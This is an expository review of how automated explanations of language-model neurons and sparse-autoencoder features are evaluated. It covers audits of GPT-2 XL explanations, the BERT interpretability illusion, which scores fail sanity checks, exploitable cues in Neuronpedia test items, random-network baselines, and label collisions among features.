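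## The GPT-2 XL neurons: explanations that fail on text the score rarely samples

OpenAI scored each GPT-2 XL explanation on only a few texts. Later in 2023, Jing Huang and four colleagues tested some of the best-scoring explanations on other texts in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They found that half of the texts that activated a typical neuron contained nothing its explanation mentioned.

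### An audit of 300 explanations

Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from those whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, more than OpenAI had reported. They took each explanation to mean that the neuron is active on everything the explanation names and on nothing else. The explanation "days of the week" would therefore be too broad if its neuron were inactive on "Thursday", and incomplete if the neuron were active on "pizza".

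To look for the first kind of error, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and write a sentence around each. To look for the second kind, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the words responsible fitted the explanation. They checked the resulting sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the ambiguous ones. They then calculated two fractions:

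$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{texts that fit the explanation and activate the neuron}}{\text{texts that fit the explanation}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{texts that fit the explanation and activate the neuron}}{\text{texts that activate the neuron}}$$

Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, averaged 0.56. Pairing the explanations with random neurons gave an F1 of 0.00, so the explanations did contain information about their own neurons.

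The original scores of the 300 explanations barely correlated with their F1 scores (about −0.1). We should expect a weak correlation, because all the original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens correlations. The result suggests that among the explanations people would be most inclined to trust, a higher score is not a reason to trust one more than another. It doesn't show that an explanation scoring 0.2 is as good as one scoring 0.9.

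The audit also counted any activation above zero as active, so a weak response to an unrelated word lowered recall as much as a strong one. A simulation score depends mostly on large activations, so this threshold probably explains some of the disagreement between the two measures.

Strictness doesn't account for all the errors. One neuron had the explanation "days of the week", but it was also consistently active on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on". The days that failed to activate it had no "on" before them. Another neuron had the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The team wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "a minor turning point" and "a major turning point", and the neuron responded about equally to both kinds. If the explainer's excerpts all happened to mention small changes, they contained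 no evidence that the neuron might respond to changes of any size.

The team inspected 100 explanations that had left something out. At least six omitted the opposite of the concept they named, as with a neuron for "below" that was also active on "above". More often, the neuron was active on something coherent but unrelated to its explanation. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that single neurons might be the wrong thing to explain. That conclusion looks weaker given later findings in favour of neurons, and Arora and colleagues have since built a method for tracing a model's computation through them. The errors in the explanations would remain even if that conclusion were wrong, since an explanation of any unit can leave something out.

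### The "2000 and 2001" calculation

Huang and colleagues used an imaginary neuron to show how a poor explanation can earn a high score. The neuron is active only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". On a test set with equal numbers of sentences about each year, the explanation's precision is 0.5. OpenAI's score, however, used ten texts, of which five were the neuron's strongest and five were random. The strongest texts all contain "2000", and the simulator predicts those activations correctly. The mistake affects the score only if "2001" also appears somewhere in the sample. If a fraction $n$ of all texts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random texts does is

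$$1 - (1 - n)^5 \approx 5n$$

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random texts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of samples, the random texts contain no evidence against the wrong explanation, which can therefore score as well as the right one.

The calculation leaves out the chance that "2001" appears in one of the five strongest texts. That chance may be larger, because a text that mentions 2000 is more likely than most to mention 2001 too. If one in fifty such texts does, the probability that at least one of the five contains "2001" is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%.

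Even then the score would hardly fall. Suppose each of the ten texts has 64 tokens, "2000" appears once in each of the five strongest, and "2001" appears once in the whole sample. Suppose also that the neuron's activation is always either 0 or 10, and that the simulator predicts 10 for both years. It is then right on 639 of the 640 tokens, and the correlation is

$$r = \frac{640 \times 5 - 5 \times 6}{\sqrt{5 \times 635 \times 6 \times 634}} \approx 0.91$$

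This is still well above 0.8. If ten texts contained "2000" and ten others contained "2001", the correlation would be about 0.70.

We would need about 3,000 random texts for a 95% chance of including "2001" at least once (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999). But anyone who suspects that the explanation is too broad can write a sentence containing "2001". The audit similarly used GPT-3.5 to write sentences from the explanation, which is why it revealed errors that the original score had not.

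### One unit in four datasets

The problem is worse when every text comes from one source, because random samples from a model's training data at least cover many kinds of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's last layer can summarise a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They called each of these coordinates a neuron, although it is not a hidden unit of an MLP layer. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and, for a given coordinate, looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that gave it the highest values.

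In a collection of questions from Quora, the top sentences for coordinate 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who had seen only one of these datasets would have had a clear and specific explanation that the other datasets didn't support.

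Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top sentences or random ones from the same dataset. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for individual coordinates, but in only 14% of the random sets. On average, each coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The annotators also looked at top sentences for random directions, which mix all the coordinates in arbitrary proportions, and both found patterns in 82% of those sets. So when a unit's top sentences have something in common, we cannot infer that the model uses that unit to represent it, because an arbitrary direction would probably have yielded a pattern too.

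Bolukbasi and colleagues gave three reasons for the illusion. First, the datasets occupy different regions of the space of sentence vectors, so each dataset's top sentences come from a different region. Second, within a region, BERT puts similar sentences close together, and the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and therefore alike. Third, people are prone to see patterns. One annotator found 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another found 23 patterns in 40 sets.

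The song explanation could still be right about the strongest activations if Wikipedia contained few questions about songs, so that its top sentences produced only weak activations. This may be true for some coordinates. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38% of the comparisons between two datasets. In the rest, all of one dataset's top sentences produced stronger activations than the other's. But an explanation that is right only about the strongest activations is incomplete if the weaker ones affect what the model does.

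Weaker activations do seem to matter, at least in image models. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set each unit of an image classifier to zero and measured the effect on the classifier's accuracy and loss on each image. The images that activated a unit most strongly had more effect than average, but were too few to account for much of the total. The top 0.2% of images accounted for about 1.5% of a unit's effect, and the top 10% for about 31%. One unit responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower levels to dog-like animals. An explainer shown only the strongest images would probably have written "snow", and that explanation would have scored well on similar images.

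### Which scores fall when an explanation gets worse

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores themselves. They described each scoring method using two lists, one of the unit's activation on every input and one of the inputs to which the explanation applies. They rewrote the methods of 19 earlier studies in this form and compared 18 scores.

To illustrate how a score can mislead, they used a unit that is active on pets and six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" has a recall of 1, because every picture that activates the unit shows an animal. "Dog" has a precision of 1, because every dog activates it. Neither score alone would lead us to prefer "pet". A measure that penalises both mistakes does, since it gives "pet" 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. (This measure is intersection over union, the number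 of pictures that fit the explanation and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either.)

They turned this into two checks that each make a good explanation worse. The missing labels test makes the explanation too narrow by removing a random half of the inputs it applies to. The extra labels test makes it too broad by adding random inputs until it applies to twice as many. A good score should fall in both tests. The researchers ran the checks on units from image and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, in over 90% of cases. The table shows results for some of the scores on real units.

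| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |

AUC is the ranking probability that van der Ben and colleagues used as their detection score, with ties counting as half. It fails because most units are rarely active. Suppose that a unit is active on a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs and that an explanation applies to all of these and to an equal number of others. The mistaken labels then fall on a fraction $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ of the inactive inputs, so

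$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

If the unit is active on one input in a thousand, AUC is 0.9995, even though half of the explanation's predictions of activity are wrong. F1 would be 0.67 no matter how rare the activity is.

The top-and-random sample fails for the same reason as in the "2000 and 2001" example. The researchers used 25 of the strongest inputs and 25 random ones. If the extra labels fall on one input in a thousand, the random inputs have about a 2.5% chance of including one. Correlation passed both checks when they calculated it over all inputs, so the problem is how people choose the texts, not correlation itself. Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains why Huang's team found low F1 scores for explanations that OpenAI had scored highly.

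Passing these checks is necessary but doesn't show that a score is good. The researchers also tested how well each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, using units whose function they already knew, mostly the output units of classifiers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation over all inputs reached 0.88 and the top-and-random version reached 0.66. The researchers acknowledge that hidden neurons may behave differently from output units.

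Scoring every input takes a lot of compute, particularly when a language model has to read each one. Alternatively, a researcher can keep the extra inputs that strongly activate the neuron but give each one less weight, in proportion to how much the sample over-represents them. That removes the bias towards broad explanations, but it doesn't help if the sample contains no "2001". Texts written to fit the explanation would supply such cases. They shouldn't be the only test, because the researcher usually treats all other texts as not fitting, and some of them will fit. Huang's team avoided this problem by measuring precision on written texts and recall on existing ones.

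In the same paper, Oikarinen and colleagues also consider judging an explanation by comparing it with a "correct" description written by people. They think this is unreliable because it assumes every neuron has a single correct description in words, but a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or to a visual pattern that nobody has a word for. They also think a complete account should cover a neuron's effect on the output as well as the inputs that activate it, and that these may need different explanations. Their doubt is more modest than Quine's, because they think only that for some neurons no short phrase fits very well. We can still measure which of two imperfect phrases fits better.

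### What "specifically periods" means

To test an explanation, we have to know which texts it applies to. OpenAI's method produced the explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Huang and colleagues point out that this could mean all punctuation that ends a sentence, with full stops as the main example, or only full stops. Only the first reading includes question marks. Other explanations, such as "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", have the same form. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover toppings, all Italian food, or both.

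A vague explanation is hard to refute. If the neuron fires on question marks, we can say that they are sentence-ending punctuation, and if it doesn't, we can say that the explanation specified periods. We would then be treating two rival explanations as one and choosing between them after seeing the result.

Simulation scoring hides this problem because the simulator must use one reading to predict a number for the question mark. The score applies only to that reading. A different simulator, or a person who later uses the label to search for neurons, may use the other one. When two people disagree about whether a label is right, it would help if each first wrote down what they expect for a few borderline words.

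Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a formal language instead, such as a programming language. This would work well for a neuron that responds to spelling or punctuation, because a short program can specify exactly which strings count. It would be much harder for a neuron that responds to flirtation or legal threats. Vague words are useful for concepts like these because people can apply them to cases that no one listed in advance. For such neurons, a phrase with examples on either side of the boundary may be as precise as we can get.

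### Using explanations to choose neurons to alter

A vague label can also fit neurons with different functions. A neuron in an early layer might detect a number and one in a middle layer might compare two numbers, but both could be labelled "numerical values". Editing a model requires knowing which neurons affect its behaviour, so Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations could identify those neurons.

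The team copied activations from one text to another. The model completes "The year after 2000 is" with "2001" and "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". Suppose we record a neuron's activation on the first text and impose it while the model processes the second. If the neuron carries the information about the year, the output should change to "2001". The team measured how often the output changed as expected across 256 pairs of texts.

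They chose six concepts that appear in about 80,000 of the explanations, including numbers, verbs and locations, and set two tasks for each. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. Because altering one neuron rarely changes an answer, they altered groups of increasing size, from 1% to 100% of the available neurons. They selected the neurons in three ways: at random, by how well OpenAI's explanations matched the concept, and by a simple measure of how strongly each neuron's activation was associated with the relevant words in the test texts.

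On most tasks, altering the neurons chosen by explanation changed the answer about as often as altering neurons chosen at random. The only exception was numbers, where the explanations still did much worse than the simple association measure. In the first layer, altering the 20% of neurons with the strongest association produced 80% of the effect of altering them all. Altering a single neuron was not enough in any of the tasks.

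The success of the association measure makes it less likely that the explanations were right about what activates each neuron and the neurons just had little effect on the tasks. Neurons that were active on numbers did affect the tasks about numbers, so an accurate set of labels should have picked out many of the same neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the association measure, because it used the test texts while the explanations came from other texts. Still, part of the failure probably has the same cause as the low precision and recall, and better labels for inputs would reduce it. They wouldn't eliminate it, because a label can be right about every input without describing how the neuron affects the rest of the model.

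### Goodman's grue and the untested texts

However many texts we test, some explanations will give the same predictions for all of them but different predictions for other texts. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point about scientific evidence in general with an invented word, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines it relative to a chosen future time $t$: a thing is grue if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first hypothesis implies that an emerald first examined after $t$ will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue.

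Goodman argued that "grue", whose definition mentions a time, is no more artificial than "green". He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and bleen otherwise", and they would think our word was artificial. The form of the two languages therefore doesn't show which is better for making predictions. Goodman preferred whichever word people have used more in past predictions, and called such words better entrenched.

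A sample of texts can play the same role as the time $t$ in Goodman's definition of "grue". Coordinate 221 in BERT could be explained as "questions about the meaning of a song", or as "questions about the meaning of a song in text from Quora, and sentences that open with a date in text from Wikipedia". Both explanations make the same predictions for every sentence in the Quora dataset. The second looks as contrived as "grue", and by Goodman's rule we would choose the first, but the second better describes how the coordinate behaved on Wikipedia text. This doesn't refute the rule, which Goodman meant for hypotheses that fit the evidence so far equally well, but it shows that the more familiar explanation can turn out to be worse when tested on more text.

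Rival explanations of a neuron are easier to test than rival claims about emeralds, because anyone with a copy of the model can run an untested text today, without waiting for $t$ to pass. If two people disagree about whether a neuron responds to "2000" alone or to "2001" as well, they can check in seconds.

They can't do this for every possible rival. GPT-2 XL has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are around 10³⁰⁰ different texts of 64 tokens, and for any sample there can be explanations that fail only on texts outside it. But this is only underdetermination, as with the two "stop" explanations, because the model's weights determine the neuron's activation on every text, including those nobody has run through the model.

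The rival explanations here are all input-separable: "days of the week" versus "certain words after 'on'", small changes versus changes of any size, and the two readings of "specifically periods". Better sampling is therefore enough to resolve the choice between them. It may rule out all the candidates, as it did with the first three guesses about coordinate 221, but the neuron's activity on the new texts then provides evidence for a better explanation.

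Better sampling means choosing texts on which the explanations disagree and including more than ordinary prose. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a November 2026 post discussing new neuron explanations from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that it matters which texts the explanations came from, because researchers want to interpret models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes testing the explanations on gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, developers' instructions to their models, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and made-up patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A random sample of ordinary web text would contain very little of this, so an explanation could be wrong about all of it and still score close to 1.

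## The GPT-2 small features: high scores without reading the explanation

The GPT-2 XL explanations scored well because the test texts rarely exposed their mistakes. A more basic problem is that a score can be high whatever the explanation says. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that this was possible with the test items Neuronpedia stores for SAE features of GPT-2 small, the smallest model in the GPT-2 family. If someone could earn the same score without reading either of two rival explanations, the score is a poor reason to prefer one over the other.

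### How the test items gave away the answer

Neuronpedia's fuzzing items are short windows of text with some tokens marked. Each feature has about 20 windows where it is active and five where it is not. To make an active window, Neuronpedia's software finds the token where the feature is most active and keeps it with the eight tokens on each side, so the peak is on the ninth of 17 tokens. Chen drew 500 features at random and found the peak on the centre token in 91.3% of their active windows.

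The marks make this easy to exploit. In an active window, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the window's highest, which almost always includes the centre token. An inactive window has no activations, so the software picks positions at random. But it resets the random number generator to the same starting value each time, so all of a feature's inactive windows are marked in the same places, which almost never include the centre token.

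Anyone can therefore do well with a single rule: answer yes if the centre token has a mark, and no otherwise. The rule uses neither the explanation nor the words in the window. Chen measured its balanced accuracy, which gives the two kinds of window equal weight:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of active windows answered yes} + \text{share of inactive windows answered no}\big)$$

Someone who always answered yes would get 20 of 25 items right but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The centre rule scored 0.979. The language models that read the explanations, nearly always Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.838 over 1,001 runs on the same items.

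The score of 0.979 depends on Chen's reconstruction of which tokens Neuronpedia had marked. Neuronpedia kept the texts, the activations and the models' answers, but not the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the software's current code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. A mistake in the reconstruction would change only the positions of the marks in inactive windows. When those positions are drawn at random, the rule scores 0.880. Inactive windows have 3.6 marks on average, so a random draw marks the centre of a 17-token window about 21% of the time (3.6 / 17), and each time the rule wrongly answers yes. With random positions, the rule's average is still above the language models', but it beats them on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance.

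Counting the marks avoids this uncertainty. Active windows have 1.9 marks on average, fewer than inactive ones, because the software does not mark weakly activating tokens in active windows but counts them when it sets the number of marks in inactive ones. Answering no whenever a window has the number of marks typical of inactive windows scores 0.969, wherever the marks are.

Other software produced different cues. EleutherAI's current tool always marks the same position in inactive windows, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. For a small set of features from Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia used longer windows in which the peak could be anywhere. On these, the centre rule scored 0.552, little better than guessing, but the counting rule scored 0.981, compared with an average of 0.794 for the language models.

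Chen also worked out how well any rule based only on the marks can do:

$$\text{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \text{TV})$$

TV is the total variation distance between the patterns of marks in active and inactive windows. It is 1 if the two kinds of window never share a pattern and 0 if every pattern is equally common in both. Copying the marks of randomly chosen active windows onto the inactive ones would bring TV to about 0, and no such rule should then beat guessing. Chen derived this remedy but did not build a test with it.

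### Finding the right text or the right token

OpenAI's published files of simulation scores for GPT-2 XL contain a different cue, because each neuron's file lists its five most strongly activating texts first. For 400 neurons, Chen predicted activity on every token of the first five texts and none on the rest. These predictions scored 0.227 on average, while those of GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160. GPT-4 had not seen the order of the texts, so it could not have used this cue, and Chen thought of the rule only after looking at the data. Even so, the result shows how high someone can score just by knowing which texts contain activity.

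Suppose a neuron's activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 on one four-token text and 0, 0, 0, 0 on another. A simulator that predicts 5 on every token of the first text and 0 on every token of the second has not identified the active token, but its score is 0.38. Chen separated the two kinds of success with a standard identity:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-q)(1-\hat q)} + r_b\sqrt{q\,\hat q}$$

The first term is the within-sequence part of the score, where $r_w$ is the correlation between predictions and activations after subtracting each text's average from both. The second term is the between-sequence part, where $r_b$ is the correlation between the texts' average predictions and their average activations. Here $q$ is the fraction of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between texts, and $\hat q$ is the same fraction for the predictions. In the example, the first term is zero, so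 all of the 0.38 comes from the second.

Predicting a single number for each text can score at most $\sqrt{q}$. This maximum averaged 0.288 across the 400 neurons, so someone who knew only the average activation of each text would have comfortably beaten GPT-4. An explanation that only names the topic of the active texts can score fairly well in this way.

Chen also tested Jev as a simulator. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. It scored 0.197 on these neurons, 0.037 higher than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from the between-sequence part of the score, so Jev's advantage was mostly in telling active texts from inactive ones rather than in finding the right tokens.

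### Did the scorers use the cues?

The language models could have answered Neuronpedia's items from the marks, but they may not have. Chen looked at how three of them answered the items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. Each model had only 16 such items: 11 active windows with no mark on the centre, and five inactive windows with one. Each model correctly accepted nine or ten of the 11 and rejected all five, so they rarely followed the centre rule. It is less clear whether they used the number of marks. They tended to do better on features where the counting rule did better, but those features may have had sharper patterns of activity.

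A better test removes the position cue and checks whether the explanation still makes a difference. For 49 of the features, Chen cut new 64-token windows from ordinary web pages, placing the peak at a random position, and added windows chosen at random. Jev scored 0.331 on these natural windows. Its score fell to 0.013 when Chen gave it explanations that belonged to other features, a check known as a shuffled-explanation control. The real explanation did better than the shuffled one for 46 of the 49 features. The best rule that predicted activity at one fixed position for every feature scored 0.015. The within-sequence part contributed 0.285 of Jev's 0.331, so the explanations were helping it find the right tokens.

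Jev's developer has not disclosed its architecture or training data, so outsiders can't examine why it does well. Chen, who reports no connection with the company, uses Jev to show that a scorer can pass this test and does not recommend it over other scorers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose weights anyone can download, also depended on the explanations, scoring 0.194 with the real ones and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Llama did not clearly beat a rule that chose the best position for each feature after seeing the answers.

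With the same explanations, Jev had scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's windows. The centred peaks in those windows may have inflated the score, but the natural windows were also longer and included a larger share of inactive text, which could account for some of the difference. The ranking of the features changed less than the overall level of the scores (rank correlation 0.73), and a test Chen had planned in advance did not show that the centring had changed the ranking.

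Models trained specifically for scoring may be more likely to score well without using the explanation. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's windows to predict which tokens activate a feature. On new features, it scored 0.526 when trained with explanations and 0.438 when trained without them. Most of what it learned was evidently about the windows rather than how to use an explanation.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

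Even a score that depends on the explanation may be weak evidence of what the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found that explanations of the features often scored about as well as explanations of features from trained models.

The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had Pythia's initial weights, from before training. For the second, they redrew every weight at random, matching the average and spread of the trained weights. For the third, they redrew everything except the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output. They also ran the trained model on noise, giving each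 token a new random vector every time it appeared. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested explanations for 100 features from each SAE.

In many settings, the random and trained models had similar fuzzing scores, while the noise condition scored close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. For example, two first-layer features from the largest trained model scored 0.961 and 0.970, and two from the noise condition scored 0.503 and 0.497. The trained models had a clearer advantage at the smallest model sizes. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that explanation scores distinguished trained from random one-layer networks.

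Explanations of random networks can be accurate. One feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on "papers", and its explanation began by naming that word. Such an explanation deserves its high score, but the score is not evidence that the network has learned anything about papers. Except in the noise condition, "papers" enters the network as the same vector every time. The random weights transform that vector, but the result may still be distinctive enough for an SAE to pick out.

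Heap and colleagues propose two hypotheses about why this happens. One is that text already has the structure SAEs look for, with many rare features packed into fewer dimensions, and random networks preserve it. Suppose an incoming vector is

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

where $z$ is a long list of feature strengths, most of them near zero, $D$ packs them into a shorter vector and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a matrix of random weights $W$ gives

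$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The list $z$ is unchanged, so it is just as sparse. Only the directions that represent the features change, and an SAE can learn the new ones.

The other hypothesis is that random networks strengthen this structure or even create it. When the researchers passed artificial data through a small random network, an SAE could describe the outputs with fairly few active features, even when the inputs were unstructured noise. Word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such a network. These experiments partly supported both hypotheses, and the researchers left open which matters more in a full language model.

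The features of trained and random networks did differ in a way that average scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token $v$. The entropy is zero if a feature is active on only one token. In trained models it rose in the later layers, while in random ones it tended to stay low. Some features of the trained models were active on many different tokens and still had high-scoring explanations, which the researchers took to be a result of training on language. A feature that responds to "papers", "essays" and "manuscripts" alike is therefore better evidence of learning than one that responds only to "papers", even if both explanations score 0.95.

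The researchers claim that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs find anything of interest in trained models, but they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing.

### Randomising the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. In one version, they kept the decoder's directions within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, explanations of this SAE's features had an average detection accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE of the same type.

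That gap is barely larger than the noise in such scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a similar test five times on one SAE for the same model and estimated that differences below about 0.016 between two single runs are unreliable.

But the restricted SAE was only partly random, because its encoder trained freely. Detection tests only whether an explanation predicts when a feature is active. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions at random values instead, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. So the comparison of 0.88 with 0.90 is good evidence that detection scores are a poor measure of an SAE's decoder, but weaker evidence that random patterns of activity are as easy to explain as learned ones. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

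A harder test can separate learned features from random directions more clearly. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of language models that predict clinical trial results, compared SAE features with random directions in the same layer. On a standard test, 46% of the SAE features and 20% of the random directions passed, compared with 25% and 4% on a harder test. Individual coordinates of the layer's activation vector did only slightly better than random directions, with 25% passing the standard test and 7% the harder one.

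In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested instead whether features reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights, and called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had one pointing in a similar direction. About half the features were stable. When they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, although explanations of the features could still get high detection scores. Stability therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, which explanation scores might not do.

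This check is unnecessary for neurons, because they are parts of the model and don't depend on how someone trained an SAE. Researchers still need to compare them with the neurons of an untrained copy of the model, which they could explain and score in the same way to see how many of the high scores remain.

### Before comparing two explanations

Suppose two rival explanations of a feature score 0.85 and 0.80. Before we prefer the first for its higher score, we should check that both scores fall when we substitute another feature's explanation, and that both are higher than the best score a rule that ignores explanations can get on the same items. If the explanations are supposed to describe something the model learned, we should also check whether features of an untrained copy of the model score just as high.

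These checks are much easier to pass than the comparison itself. Another feature's explanation is usually about something unrelated, so "the word 'stop'" and "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" would both easily score higher than it, and we still wouldn't know which of the two was better.

Chen also tried to choose between explanations of the same feature. Neuronpedia had 105 explanations for the 49 features, usually two each. For 36 features, the explanation that scored best on Neuronpedia's windows also scored best on the natural windows, compared with about half expected by chance. But when Chen split each set of windows in half, the two halves gave different best explanations 25% of the time in one set and 31% in the other. Comparing a half from each set gave different best explanations 29% of the time, so the differences between sets may have been just noise. With about ten natural windows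 per feature, Jev could distinguish a feature's own explanation from an unrelated one but could not reliably pick the better of two plausible ones. That would take more windows, preferably ones where the two explanations lead to different predictions.

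## The "plural nouns" label: one explanation for 101 features

An explanation that fits one feature well can fit many others just as well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) counted how often this happens among 722 SAE features that researchers had labelled by hand. The features have only 235 different labels. 82.1% of them share a label with at least one other feature, and 101 are labelled "plural nouns".

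### What a label leaves open

The features come from SAEs for two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread across 18 combinations of layer and component (such as the MLP or the attention layer). According to the labellers' notes, one is active in algebra, another in scientific text and another in several languages, while some predict particular words such as "are" or "were". Of the 70 features in the collection with notes, 39 have a note containing a word like "mostly" or "except", so the labellers knew that many of their labels were rough.

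McCann measured how much a label tells us about which feature it belongs to. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. If $n_a$ features share label $a$, someone who knows the label still needs $\log_2 n_a$ bits. Averaged over all $N = 722$ features, the remaining uncertainty is

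$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 n_a = 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

A label therefore supplies 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of the information needed to identify a feature. The other 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features, since 2^2.85 is about 7.2.

The uncertainty varies widely between labels. 129 labels each identify a single feature, whereas "plural nouns" leaves log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits of uncertainty about which feature it describes. That label accounts for about a third of the average uncertainty (101/722 × 6.66 = 0.93). Knowing a feature's layer and component would help, but each combination would still contain an average of 5.6 "plural nouns" features. McCann treated labels as the same only if their wording was identical, so "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three labels. Comparing labels by meaning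 would find more overlap.

### Scoring a feature against its neighbours

A detection score can't show any of this because it is calculated for each feature separately. McCann states as a proposition that if two features have the same explanation and are active on exactly the same test texts, any score of this kind must be the same for both.

The proposition is correct, but few pairs of features meet its condition. Suppose one of the 101 features is active only on plural nouns in algebra. Random texts contain many other plural nouns, so a scoring model given the label "plural nouns" will often predict activity where there is none, which will lower the label's score. Detection can therefore penalise a label for being too broad, but it does not test whether the label fits another feature equally well.

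McCann's proposed remedy is a discrimination score, which tests whether an explanation distinguishes a feature $f$ from similar ones. It has four steps:

1. Record which texts in a large collection activate each feature.
2. Find the $k$ features most similar to $f$, measured by the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate either. Call this set $D(f)$.
3. For each similar feature $g$, draw pairs of texts. In each pair, one text $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and the other, $t^-$, activates $g$ but not $f$.
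4. Give a language model the explanation of $f$ and ask how likely each text is to activate the feature.

The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives $t^+$ the higher probability:

$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in D(f)} \Pr\big[\,J(t^+, E) > J(t^-, E)\,\big]$$

Here $E$ is the explanation of $f$ and $J(t, E)$ is the probability that the model assigns to activity on text $t$. For the algebra feature, $t^+$ might be "both roots are real" and $t^-$ "the samples were frozen". Both texts contain plural nouns, so given the explanation "plural nouns", the model should assign them similar probabilities and the score will be close to 0.5. Given "plural nouns in algebra", it should assign a higher probability to the first. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that the test takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score.

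If two features are always active together, there are no texts to draw in the third step. The score therefore cannot be computed for the features in McCann's proposition, and telling them apart would require evidence about their effects.

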